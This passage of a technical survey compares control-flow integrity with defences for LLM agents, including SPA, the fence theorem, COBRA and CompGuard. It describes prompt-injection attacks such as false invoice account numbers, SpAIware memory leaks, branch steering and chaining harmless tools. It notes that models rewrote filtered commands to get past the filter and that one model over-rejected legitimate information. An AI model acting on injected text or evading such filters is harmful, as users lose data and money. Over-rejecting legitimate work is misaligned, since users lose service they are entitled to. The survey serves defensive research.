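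Some systems divide work among several agents. One might read mail, another make payments, and a third coordinate them. An attacker who misleads the coordinator may be able to bring in an agent the task does not need. Earlier defences use a model to check whether each message between agents serves the user's goal. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* shows attacks that evade these defences even when advanced models do the checking.

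*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes an alternative, ControlValve, which resembles the original CFI more closely than the other designs do. ControlValve generates a control-flow graph for the group of agents and keeps every run within it. It also generates rules about the circumstances in which each agent may be called. For the invoice, the graph might let the coordinator call the mail agent and then the payment agent, but not an agent that manages files.

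### Plans that span several requests

The discussion so far has assumed that the user makes only one request. Girrens and Wang consider a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saves the invoice's text and gives it to the planner on Tuesday, an instruction hidden in the text can influence the new plan. Even without such an instruction, the saved account number may belong to the attacker.

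Their system, SPA, stores each result as a value, its labels, and a description of what the value represents. Monday's planner writes the description without reading the invoice. Tuesday's planner receives only that description, which is enough for it to add a step that retrieves the value. The step also retrieves the original labels, so untrusted data stays untrusted after being stored overnight.

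SPA calls its planner once per request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, and repeat steps for each item in a list. A plan cannot do arithmetic or define functions. If a plan fails a check, SPA ends the request instead of asking for a new plan, because the planner could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed.

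The check happens before any tool runs. Let *C* be the secrecy of a piece of data and *I* its trustworthiness. Data from a source *s* may go to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

Data can go to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that secret and the data is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. SPA also applies the labels of an "if" condition to every step in both branches. Unlike a taint tracker that monitors a single run, SPA can examine both branches, because the whole plan is available in advance and the plan's language keeps every dependency visible.

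With a strict policy, SPA would reject the invoice plan before it started, because the payment tool requires a trusted account number and the email is untrusted. Such rejections were common in tests. Using GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without the label checks and 29.0% with them. Without the checks, four of 949 attack runs (0.4%) succeeded, so planning first had already stopped nearly all of the attacks. Adding the checks stopped the remaining four but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by endorsing particular values.

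All these designs assume that the user's request is honest and that every tool call goes through the monitor. Their other assumptions differ:

| Design | What it guarantees | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of calls | The agent makes no call outside the list | The planner wrote a suitable list |
| Planner and quarantined model | Untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses calls | The controller has no leaks, and software verifies any answer it passes to the planner |
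| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot rewrite the program, and each call satisfies its tool's policy | The policies are correct and complete |
| FIDES | Data does not flow directly to places its labels forbid | The labels and policies are correct, and tool descriptions are honest |
| Progent | Each call satisfies the current rules | The rules are right, and untrusted text cannot loosen them |
| ControlValve | The agents call one another only as the graph and rules allow | The generated graph and rules permit nothing harmful |
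| SPA | The plan satisfies the label policy before it runs, including data saved from earlier requests | The labels and tool policies are correct |

SPA's planner normally reads the descriptions of the installed tools, so a malicious toolmaker could write a description that influences the plan. An optional mode hides the descriptions. The planner then writes its plan using hypothetical tools, and SPA tries to match them to real ones afterwards. In tests of this mode, about three-quarters of runs failed because SPA found no match.

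### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a precise way to state what a prompt injection adds. Noninterference would be too strict for an agent that answers meeting requests, because the agent has to tell other people when the user is free.

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both have the same plan and monitor, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

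To define a leak, take two runs in which the attacker sends the agent exactly the same content. The user's secrets are σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in the other. If the attacker observes something different in the two runs, then the runs leak the pair (σ₁, σ₂). The definition of relative security is:

For every two runs of the real agent that leak (σ₁, σ₂), there are two runs of the reference agent that leak (σ₁, σ₂).

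Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it is compared with.

Suppose the supplier's email tells the agent to send back the user's bank balance, and the model follows the instruction. The attacker then receives a different message if the balance is £100 than if it is £200. The reference agent never sends the balance, so nothing the attacker writes could make it leak the same information. The real agent is therefore not relatively secure.

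The two reference runs may use a different email from the one in the real runs. Dongol's example is an agent that may send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker uses an injection to obtain the calendar, the agent still counts as secure, because an honest meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. If the attacker also obtains a password reset code, the agent does not count as secure, because no meeting request would have obtained that.

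This flexibility makes the definition weak in some cases. For example, a reference agent might answer each question by telling the attacker only whether one guess at a secret number is right. For any two possible secrets, some guess distinguishes them, so the real agent counts as secure even if an injection makes it reveal the whole number. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's inputs cannot depend on the secrets.

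### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that takes tools away when the agent first reads untrusted text. It keeps a set *T* of the tools the agent may use and allows a call only if the tool it uses is in *T*. At the first untrusted read, the monitor replaces *T* with *T* − *R*, where *R* is the set of tools to revoke.

Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, under the following conditions:

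- *R* includes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
- No later input from the user or another trusted source gives any of those tools back.
- Each injected instruction makes the agent attempt one tool call and changes nothing else. The call's arguments may contain any secret in the agent's memory.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. The model does not decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
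- A tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it. This excludes a search engine run by the attacker, which could choose its reply after seeing the query.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it, but not their timing. The proof compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between one read and the next.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the proof also requires that the model cannot go on obeying injected instructions forever.

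The proof relies on the model having no injected instruction to follow before the first untrusted read. From that read onward, the monitor silently blocks every injected call. The reference agent can wait while a call is blocked, and otherwise both agents take the same steps under the same monitor. The attacker therefore observes the same thing from both, which also satisfies the stricter uniform definition. Dongol checked the whole theory in Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies every step of a proof. The theory is about 31,600 lines long.

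The fence has to be in place by the first untrusted read because the model might obey an instruction at any later moment. The consequences of delay are easy to see with an agent that reads both an email and the user's bank balance:

| Order of events | What an injected call could send to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Read email, read balance, revoke tools | The balance and anything else in memory |
| Read email, revoke tools, read balance | Anything that was already in memory |
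| Revoke tools, read email, read balance | Nothing |

Dongol took the idea of relative security from research on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early based on a prediction of which ones it will need. There, a programmer can put a barrier just before the instruction that would leak a secret. An injected tool call is not in the plan, so the designer has no such place for a barrier and must block the tools before the injected text arrives.

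The theorem also depends on seven assumptions about the software around the agent:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted software carries out the plan | The model makes the planned calls itself and changes one |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time | The agent uses a browser that the monitor does not control |
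| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The text arrives before the fence takes effect |
| Silent denials | The attacker sees no effect of a refused call | An error message reveals what the agent tried to do |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing the user a reply loads an image from the attacker's website |
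| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | An instruction survives in long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources treated as trusted | The agent trusts a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

The assumption about fresh sessions has failed in a real product. In the SpAIware attack, a web page or document caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction leaked the user's messages by making ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained them. Dongol models this attack and proves that a fence can prevent the leak if it treats the memory as untrusted and revokes the relevant tools whenever the agent loads that memory.

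The theorem also depends on the condition that an injection makes only one call. If an injected instruction could overwrite a variable with a secret, the plan's own next message might send that secret out, and the monitor would allow it. Dongol proves a second version of the theorem for injected programs that make many calls. This version requires the runtime to discard anything such a program writes, and the fence to block reads as well as calls.

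In Dongol's analysis, FIDES's rule that important calls need a trusted context is a fence of this kind. It has the same disadvantage for the invoice, because the agent has to read the email before paying, and if the fence then revokes the payment tool, it blocks the payment the user asked for. The definition of relative security does not count this as a failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and cannot pay either. For the same reason, a monitor that refused every call would satisfy the definition.

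The designer could leave the payment tool available and revoke the others. The theorem would then apply only if no injected instruction could call the payment tool, perhaps because only the trusted software that carries out the plan has access to it. Even then, the theorem covers leaks of the user's data but not attacks that make the agent do harm without revealing any. It also takes the plan as given, much as the 2005 proof for CFI took the control-flow graph as given. If the email contains the attacker's account number, step 3 can send the money there without departing from the plan or contradicting the theorem.

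## Can untrusted data misdirect an agent that keeps to its plan?

### The right steps with the wrong account number

Suppose an attacker breaks into the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with a false account number. The agent makes every planned call in the right order but sends the money to the attacker.

The attacker could also leave the visible account number unchanged and hide an instruction in the email that makes the quarantined model return a different one. A monitor that checks only the order of calls and the format of the values would miss both attacks, because it would still receive an account number and an amount, as it would from a genuine invoice.

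This closely resembles a data-only attack on a program. Only the account number is wrong, just as only the name of the program to start was wrong in the attack on the web server Null HTTPD.

The attack on Null HTTPD needed a bug that let a visitor overwrite a setting visitors were never supposed to control, but an attacker needs no bug in the agent to supply a false account number, because under the invoice plan the agent takes the number from the email. Data-flow integrity for programs would not flag the number, because it comes from the source the plan specifies. The Nimda worm is a closer match in this respect, since it corrupted no memory. To prevent the false payment, the designer has to decide which values an outsider may supply.

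An attacker who controls the arguments to an agent's commands can do serious harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Plans with many branches

The invoice plan has three steps in a fixed order, with no branches. An agent that operates a computer through its screen needs a more complicated plan, because the planner cannot predict what the screen will show. The browser may already be open, a cookie notice may cover the page, or a click may fail. Foerster and colleagues had planners write programs that covered such possibilities in advance, and compared these programs with plans for AgentDojo, where agents use typed tools. A typed tool has a clear purpose and named arguments, such as the recipient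 and subject of an email.

| Average per plan | Typed tools | Screen, basic planning prompt | Screen, prompt asking for checks and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in the longest plans are fallbacks that go unused in any given run. In the plans for typed tools, 79.4% of branches depended only on values inside the plan, whereas the longest plans for screen agents rely heavily on a model's reports of what is on the screen. These extra branches are hard to give up, since one agent completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts with the basic prompt and 35 with the fuller one.

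At a typical branch, the quarantined model describes the screen. A second call to a quarantined model compares that description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the software running the plan follows the matching branch. The planner wrote every branch without seeing any untrusted content, so the agent has control-flow integrity. But the choice of branch depends on the screen, which an outsider may partly control.

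Foerster and colleagues call the resulting attack branch steering. An attacker uses untrusted content to push the agent down a branch that its plan allows but its user would not want. For example, an agent might mistake an advertisement for a cookie notice, follow its plan for dismissing notices, and end up on the advertiser's website.

Branch steering resembles the attack on the SSH server's login check, where CFI permits either branch and false data selects the wrong one. However, the SSH attack produced a sequence of steps that never occurs in a legitimate run. The steered agent's record shows a reported cookie notice and then a click to dismiss it, the same steps that a legitimate page with a cookie notice would produce. In its tool calls, branch steering is therefore closer to a data-only attack.

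Foerster and colleagues tested whether a second check could catch false observations. One defence compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying code, and another asked a different model to check the answer. The first stopped some attacks, but each defence let others through. Checks aimed at a narrow kind of attack missed other kinds, and broader checks raised too many false alarms on ordinary tasks.

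The researchers left out data-flow policies like CaMeL's because such policies need actions with a clear meaning. A rule can limit whom an agent emails, but a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file.

Control-flow integrity still restricts a misdirected agent to the actions in its plan. It also makes some goals much harder for an attacker to reach. One false observation may be enough to misdirect a generic routine such as dismissing a cookie notice, but misdirecting a transfer of funds could take several coordinated false observations that fit the agent's particular plan.

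### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, treat branch steering as a failure of data-flow integrity. For agents, this is the rule that untrusted data may not choose the branch taken or set security-critical arguments. Their system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content:

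1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary software lists the program's actions and branches.
3. The planner adds limits to each branch, such as which sites and tools it may use and which values each field may contain.
4. As the program runs, the quarantined model reports what it sees in a fixed format, such as a number or a date. Ordinary code uses the report to select a branch and switches on that branch's limits.
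5. Ordinary software checks every outgoing web request and call to an external tool against those limits.

COBRA checks requests instead of clicks because the request usually reveals what a click will do. If a branch permits a payment of $40, COBRA blocks a request to pay $80, whatever the screen showed. Limits from an outer branch still apply inside an inner one, and a branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it.

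These limits are weaker than full data-flow integrity, because untrusted data may still select a branch if the resulting action stays within the limits. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy whichever of two lamps has better reviews, for up to $50. The limits can stop the agent from spending $80 or buying anything other than the two lamps, but a false review can still decide which lamp it buys.

COBRA treats the account number for the invoice payment as security-critical, so it must come from the user's request or from a source the plan authorises, such as the user's own list of suppliers. If neither can provide it, COBRA asks the user before the agent starts. This stops the false payment, but the user has to do part of the job they wanted to delegate.

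Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, their set of 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medical doses. Some tasks appear in several versions, giving 199 attack cases. An ordinary agent could attempt only 74 of these, because the rest involve features it lacks. On those 74, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against the ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with a planner and a quarantined model but no limits on branches. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA.

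On harmless tasks, COBRA kept 97% of the unrestricted agent's success rate. It blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless cases. The 97% doesn't reflect the larger loss from planning in advance, because both agents do that.

The researchers also repeated each attack with the relevant part of COBRA switched off:

| Part switched off | What the attack tried to do | Cases | Attacks that succeeded |
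|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | Change a value in a permitted request | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on destinations | Send a permitted action to a forbidden address | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on calls to external tools | Use a forbidden tool or argument | 15 | 67% |
| Sharing of limits between web requests and tools | Switch from one channel to the other | 72 | 100% |
| Rules on trusted sources | Supply a critical value from untrusted content | 33 | 55% |
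| Detection of changed descriptions | Alter a site or tool description after the user approved it | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from reading | Add an action outside the plan | 9 | 67% |
| Expiry of permissions | Use a permission from an earlier branch | 10 | 100% |
| Combination of limits in nested branches | Escape an outer branch's limits | 5 | 80% |

Overall, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded when the researchers switched off the corresponding part of the defense. Another check blocked the rest. This is good evidence that each part helps block attacks.

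The agent without limits failed against 89% of the attacks meant to add an action outside the plan, which is surprising because its design should prevent such actions. A possible explanation is that a planned click can trigger an unplanned web request.

COBRA's 0% attack success rate depends on the benchmark's definition of success, which counts an attack only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. A harmful action that the planner's limits wrongly allowed would not count, and neither would a false review that steered the agent to the worse of two permitted lamps. The result is therefore better evidence that COBRA enforces its limits than that the planner chose the right ones.

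COBRA also needs an approved description of a site's operations to identify what each web request does. It can then allow a comment but forbid a change to the site's access keys. Without a description, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA with and without these descriptions on WASP, an existing set of attacks on web agents. Without descriptions, COBRA blocked all five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. With descriptions, it blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of text the agent was allowed to post, and neither version could check that meaning.

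Websites rarely publish such descriptions, so the researchers built a tool to draft them. The drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another.

Some harmful effects don't appear in any request. If a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the price, COBRA has to rely on the price shown on the screen. A malicious tool can do something harmful in response to a normal call. Desktop programs can also write files or send email without using the channels that COBRA monitors.

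### When the decision itself is wrong

Sometimes the user asks the agent to make a decision, as with the two lamps. Agents also review papers, shortlist job applicants and assess evidence, and someone can distort these judgements without changing any tool call. For example, an agent would send a biased review to the same editor, in the same format, as a fair one.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call protection against this judgement integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let δ be an addition or change to the data that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not alter the answer of a correct reasoner. For every such δ, judgement integrity requires

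*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ δ is the data with the change applied. In their example, the authors of a paper insert a sentence saying that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field. The sentence adds nothing to the paper's scientific contribution, so the reviewing agent should give the same score with or without it.

By their assessment, CaMeL fully prevents outsiders from adding instructions and fully controls where data may go, but does nothing for judgement integrity. Tools that detect and remove injected instructions help a little, because some distortions come from explicit instructions. (Qu and colleagues also use the term "data flow integrity", but mainly for keeping sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations, which is not the property COBRA enforces.)

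*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) comes close to testing the condition directly. The researchers asked models to choose between two products matched on price, rating and specifications. One listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it. These statements contain the same information, so the difference in wording should not affect the choice. The researchers then raised the price of the first product until the model chose it only half the time.

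For headphones, GPT-4o reached that point only when the first product cost 22.3% more. Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference for either wording. GPT-4o showed no preference between listings that gave a figure as a percentage and those that gave it as a fraction. So a model can satisfy the condition for one irrelevant change and violate it for another. Most of the models tested were old by late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

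Claims of authority and popularity are harder to classify. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that in paper review, cues such as a famous laboratory's name lowered the accuracy of every model tested. But a claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be real evidence that a product is good, so Buecheler and colleagues measure the influence of such claims without calling all of it bias.

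False evidence can also be much more effective than hidden instructions. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models search results in which some pages promoted an attacker's product or service. Instructions hidden in a page led the models to recommend the promoted product or service in 0.3% of cases on average. The rate was 37.2% when the attacker faked an authoritative source, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both. Across all the attacks, the rate for individual models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assumed the attacker had already got these pages into the search results.

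Judgement integrity may not cover such lies. A fake study is irrelevant to a correct reasoner who knows all the facts, so it should not change the answer. But if the reasoner knows only what is in the search results, a convincing fake could reasonably change it. The invoice raises the same problem, because a false account number is highly relevant to the question "which account does this invoice name?" An agent with perfect judgement integrity could therefore still pay the attacker.

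### Could a monitor check a judgement?

Judgement integrity, like noninterference, is defined by comparing runs, so a monitor that watches one run cannot establish it. It is harder to check than noninterference because the decision is supposed to depend on the relevant parts of the untrusted data and only those.

A monitor could rerun the agent without the suspicious text and compare the decisions, but it would need to know which text is irrelevant. Under the definition, that depends on what a correct reasoner would answer, and if the monitor had a correct reasoner, the user could ask it for the decision instead. The condition also covers every possible irrelevant change, so a test can find a violation, as with the headphones, but passing any number of tests can't show that there are no others.

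In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem with agent security in general. They define several functions that a perfect monitor would need, including one that identifies which inputs caused an action and others that work out what the agent is trying to achieve. They call these oracle functions because each specifies what a monitor would have to know, and a perfect version may not exist.

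A second model could imperfectly monitor the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible models acting as judges were to 12 kinds of bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an overall score of 10.2, compared with 35.2 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, where lower is better, but it was still highly susceptible to several of the biases.

Making a model more suspicious can also lead it to reject legitimate information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model that no false search results had fooled, but in a separate test by Chen, Ren and colleagues that involved no attack, it rejected a legitimate agent framework in eight of ten cases. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies agents that judge other systems' work, similarly finds that suppressing the influence of outside cues can remove helpful corrections.

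Qu and colleagues consider the objection that judgement integrity is too vague to be useful. They reply that the difficulty is a reason to define it explicitly, because defences otherwise overlook the problem. They also accept that no existing technique can guarantee it. The definition is most useful for testing, where researchers can make changes they already know to be irrelevant, but it gives a monitor no rule to apply to an unfamiliar document.

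A monitor can more easily limit how much one document affects the result. For product recommendations, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each review to a separate model, which may report only on fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then combines the reports. A malicious review can still get its own product the best possible report, as a fake positive review could, but it cannot change how the agent reads reviews of a competitor. The same approach works for job applications. A CV cannot make the agent ignore other candidates, though it can still list experience that the applicant does not have.

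## Do broad permissions and incomplete labels fail in agents too?

Coarse-grained CFI failed because its rules specified only the kind of place a program could jump to, not whether the program needed to go there. A guardrail that allows an agent to "send a message" without specifying which message has the same weakness.

### Approving a tool or approving a call

Dongol uses a small example to show how much this matters. In a loop, an agent reads an email, reads a reply that the user has approved, and sends that reply. The monitor blocks any message without an approval, and each approval covers one message.

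Suppose an attacker's email tells the agent to send the user's private data to the attacker. If the model obeys just after the user approves a reply, the monitor allows the call, because the approval covers the next message whatever it contains. The injected message uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. A monitor that checked only the order of calls would also allow the injected message, because the plan's next step was to send a message.

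In another version of the example, the user approves the exact text of the reply. An injected call succeeds only if it sends that text, so the attacker receives only the approved replies. Dongol proves that this version is secure against any injected attempt to send a message. The proof assumes that the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages, and that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

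An attacker who can also see the timing of messages learns slightly more. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the injected call and the reply arrives on schedule. The attacker can therefore infer from the timing whether the private data matches the reply they just received, which reveals much less than the data itself would.

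Limiting the number of messages an agent can send does not remove the need to check their contents. If the agent is allowed one message and reads the attacker's email before sending it, an injected message can be sent in place of the planned one. The limit blocks the injected message if the agent has already sent its own.

A list of permitted web addresses works better, but secrets can still leak. An injected instruction could make the agent request a permitted address if a secret has one value and a forbidden address if it has another. An attacker who can tell whether the request went out learns something about the secret, even though the request contains nothing private.

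These results fit the history of CFI. A shadow stack blocks attacks that a loose rule for returns allowed, and approving the exact message similarly narrows an agent's permissions. The failure occurs because the permission is too broad, not because of anything specific to machine code.

### Do chains of permitted calls resemble code reuse?

In a code-reuse attack, every instruction the attacker runs already belongs to the program. An attacker can similarly misuse the tools an agent already has. For example, one tool might be able to read private settings but not access the network, while another can send reports but not read the settings. If the first tool can write to a file that the second can read, an agent that runs them in that order can send the private settings to a stranger.

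In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explicitly compare such attacks to ROP. They gave coding agents 32 harmless tools and tried to make the agents combine them harmfully. Without a defence, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash model completed between 72.9% and 84.5% of 354 attacks. Five scanners that inspected the tools one at a time flagged none of them, as expected for harmless tools. *AGATE* (2026) similarly argues that individually legitimate operations can be harmful in combination because of their order, arguments and permissions.

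Dongol gives a formal example of the same problem. An agent that can only read email or only fetch web pages leaks nothing, but an agent that can do both can leak the user's account number. Checking each tool separately therefore cannot show that the agent is safe.

Tools that could be used in such attacks are common. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools that work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. They judged 1,062 of them, or 8.7%, usable in attacks that steal private data, and call these tools gadgets, as in ROP. They blame agents for letting outside text influence tool calls and for giving tools more access than a task needs. As with gadget counts in CFI research, finding usable tools is weaker evidence than demonstrating a working attack.

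The main argument against the comparison is that the agents in Shah and Kathrotia's tests had no fixed plan. Some attacks used prompt injection, which succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash in 19 of the 30 trials devoted to it. An agent limited to a fixed plan would refuse any tool call added by injected text. With SPA, making the plan first stopped nearly all attacks even before any label checks. Plans for AgentDojo's tasks also average only about five tool calls, so an attacker who must work within one has very few pieces to combine. Coarse-grained CFI, by contrast, left more than a thousand gadgets even in a tiny program.

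Planning first helps less if the attacker's text is the request. Some of the attacks began with an ordinary-looking work order written by an outsider, which a user might paste into the agent. A planner that treated the order as trusted could write the whole harmful chain of actions into the plan.

Some tools are also so broad that a single permitted call is enough for an attack. A coding agent often has a tool that runs any command, and a monitor that reads only the command's text may fail to predict its effect. Shah and Kathrotia tested a text filter against attacks of this kind. Attackers succeeded in 17 of 30 matched trials without the filter and 19 of 30 with it, partly because the model rewrote commands that the filter had blocked. The filter did not reduce the number of successful attacks, though the difference is too small to show that it increased them.

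Shah and Kathrotia's own defence, CompGuard, gives each tool temporary permissions, has the operating system enforce them, and tracks private data as it moves between files. It reduced successful attacks to less than 1%, and the agent completed 98 of 100 harmless tasks with it, compared with 91 without it. They argue that CaMeL and FIDES would miss actions inside a command or an unmonitored file, but they did not test either system.

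A ROP attacker has to find the gadgets and put them in order, but an agent's model can work out the order itself, which makes the attacker's job easier. The newest of the three Gemini models completed the most attacks and the oldest completed the fewest. Shah and Kathrotia call this a scaling law, but three models from one family are weak evidence for one.

When an agent has broad tools and chooses its calls as it goes, its chains of tool calls therefore closely resemble code reuse. The resemblance is much weaker when the agent has narrow tools and a short plan.

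### Labels that miss decisions

Dongol also examines an agent that labels data as private or public. Following its plan, the agent sends a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about an email, along with the user's private notes. It then replies to the email's sender with a 1 if the answer is yes and a 0 otherwise. The monitor blocks messages that contain private data, but both numbers are constants that the planner wrote, so either reply passes the check.

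An instruction in the email can make the quarantined model base its answer on the notes. The attacker then learns one fact about the notes from whether a 1 or a 0 arrives. This is the same implicit flow as in the four-line program that set `z` to 0 or 1.

One such branch reveals only one bit, and the attacker cannot add more branches. But a plan may repeat a branch for every email in a list, and plans for screen agents contain dozens of branches. A branch leaks this way only if it leads to something the attacker can see.

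Dongol's example represents CaMeL's normal mode. In CaMeL's strict mode, a value takes on the labels of any condition that controlled it. This should close the gap, although Dongol has not proved that it does. FIDES deliberately leaves a similar gap. Another defence, f-secure, has a formal proof, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that its working version still lets implicit flows influence plans.

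The opposite error, marking too much, also recurs in agents. When CompGuard treated whole files as private, it blocked 10% of harmless tasks, because configuration files mix passwords with ordinary settings. Labelling each setting separately reduced this to 2%. In another of Dongol's examples, labels stop every leak through the quarantined model's answers, but the monitor also blocks the honest reply the user wanted.

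In the code that King and colleagues studied, all the false alarms came from following decisions, but in agents, even following copied data can block legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to tasks that span several requests, and found that SPA's label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. This was mainly because the plans passed untrusted data to important actions, which is also why the invoice payment is blocked.

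### Plans that rely on honest tools

A plan determines which tools an agent calls, but not what those tools do. If the invoice agent's payment tool came from a dishonest developer, the agent could make every planned call correctly while the tool copied the user's files. CFI had a similar gap on 32-bit Windows, where it did not cover the return from the operating system to the program.

Most plan-constrained designs assume that tools are honest. Dongol excludes malicious tools from the theory, and Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES and CaMeL both trust their tools. SPA accounts for a malicious tool that returns false results, and its labels limit what data the plan sends to that tool. But labels cannot stop a tool on the user's computer from reading files that the plan never gave it.

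Qu and colleagues call the missing protection tool integrity, which means that a tool must do only what is in its description. An image generator that secretly copies the user's login key would violate it. They rated eleven defences on tool integrity and three other properties: instruction integrity (every action comes from the user's instructions), data-flow integrity (sensitive data does not reach unauthorised destinations) and judgement integrity. A rating of "full" means the defence provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker might get around.

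| Defence | Approach | Instructions | Data flow | Judgement | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | A model removes injected instructions | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| PIA-Detection | A trained detector looks for injected instructions | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | A model compares each call with the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Rules restrict each call | Partial | Guaranteed only where a rule covers it | None | None |
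| CaMeL | A fixed program, with policies on data | Full | Full | None | None |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence, with a model judging departures from it | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| NemoClaw | A sandbox, which restricts what software can reach | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Sandboxed tools, limited permissions and filters | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SeClaw | Audits, privacy checks and injection filters | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
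| SafeClaw-R | Checks on actions, and safer versions of tools | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| SecureClaw | Audits, monitors and rules of behaviour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

None of the eleven defenses fully enforces tool integrity. The last five protect OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose users install add-ons from strangers. These five reduce the harm a malicious add-on can do, but a sandbox can't prevent misuse of the access it grants. An add-on that legitimately needs both the user's mail and the network could still send the mail to the wrong place.

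CaMeL's "full" rating for data flow also depends on how Qu and colleagues define the property. They ask whether sensitive data appears in the arguments of an unauthorised call. In Dongol's example with the 1 and the 0, the argument contains no sensitive data, so the call satisfies this definition but still reveals something about the notes.

Qu and colleagues cite evidence from skill marketplaces to show that dishonest tools are a real problem. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent can load. Citing the security company Koi, they write that one campaign, ClawHavoc, planted more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* gives lower numbers. Koi first found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 listed on ClawHub, and by 16 February 2026 it had found 824 among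 more than 10,700.

Qu and colleagues also cite an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. That audit, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected that many skills from two other marketplaces but analysed only 31,132. It counted careless code and risky practices as vulnerabilities, along with deliberate attacks. It found that 5.2% of the skills had severe problems that strongly suggested malicious intent. In a hand-checked sample, about 13% of the skills flagged by the audit's tool were false alarms, and the tool also missed some vulnerable ones.

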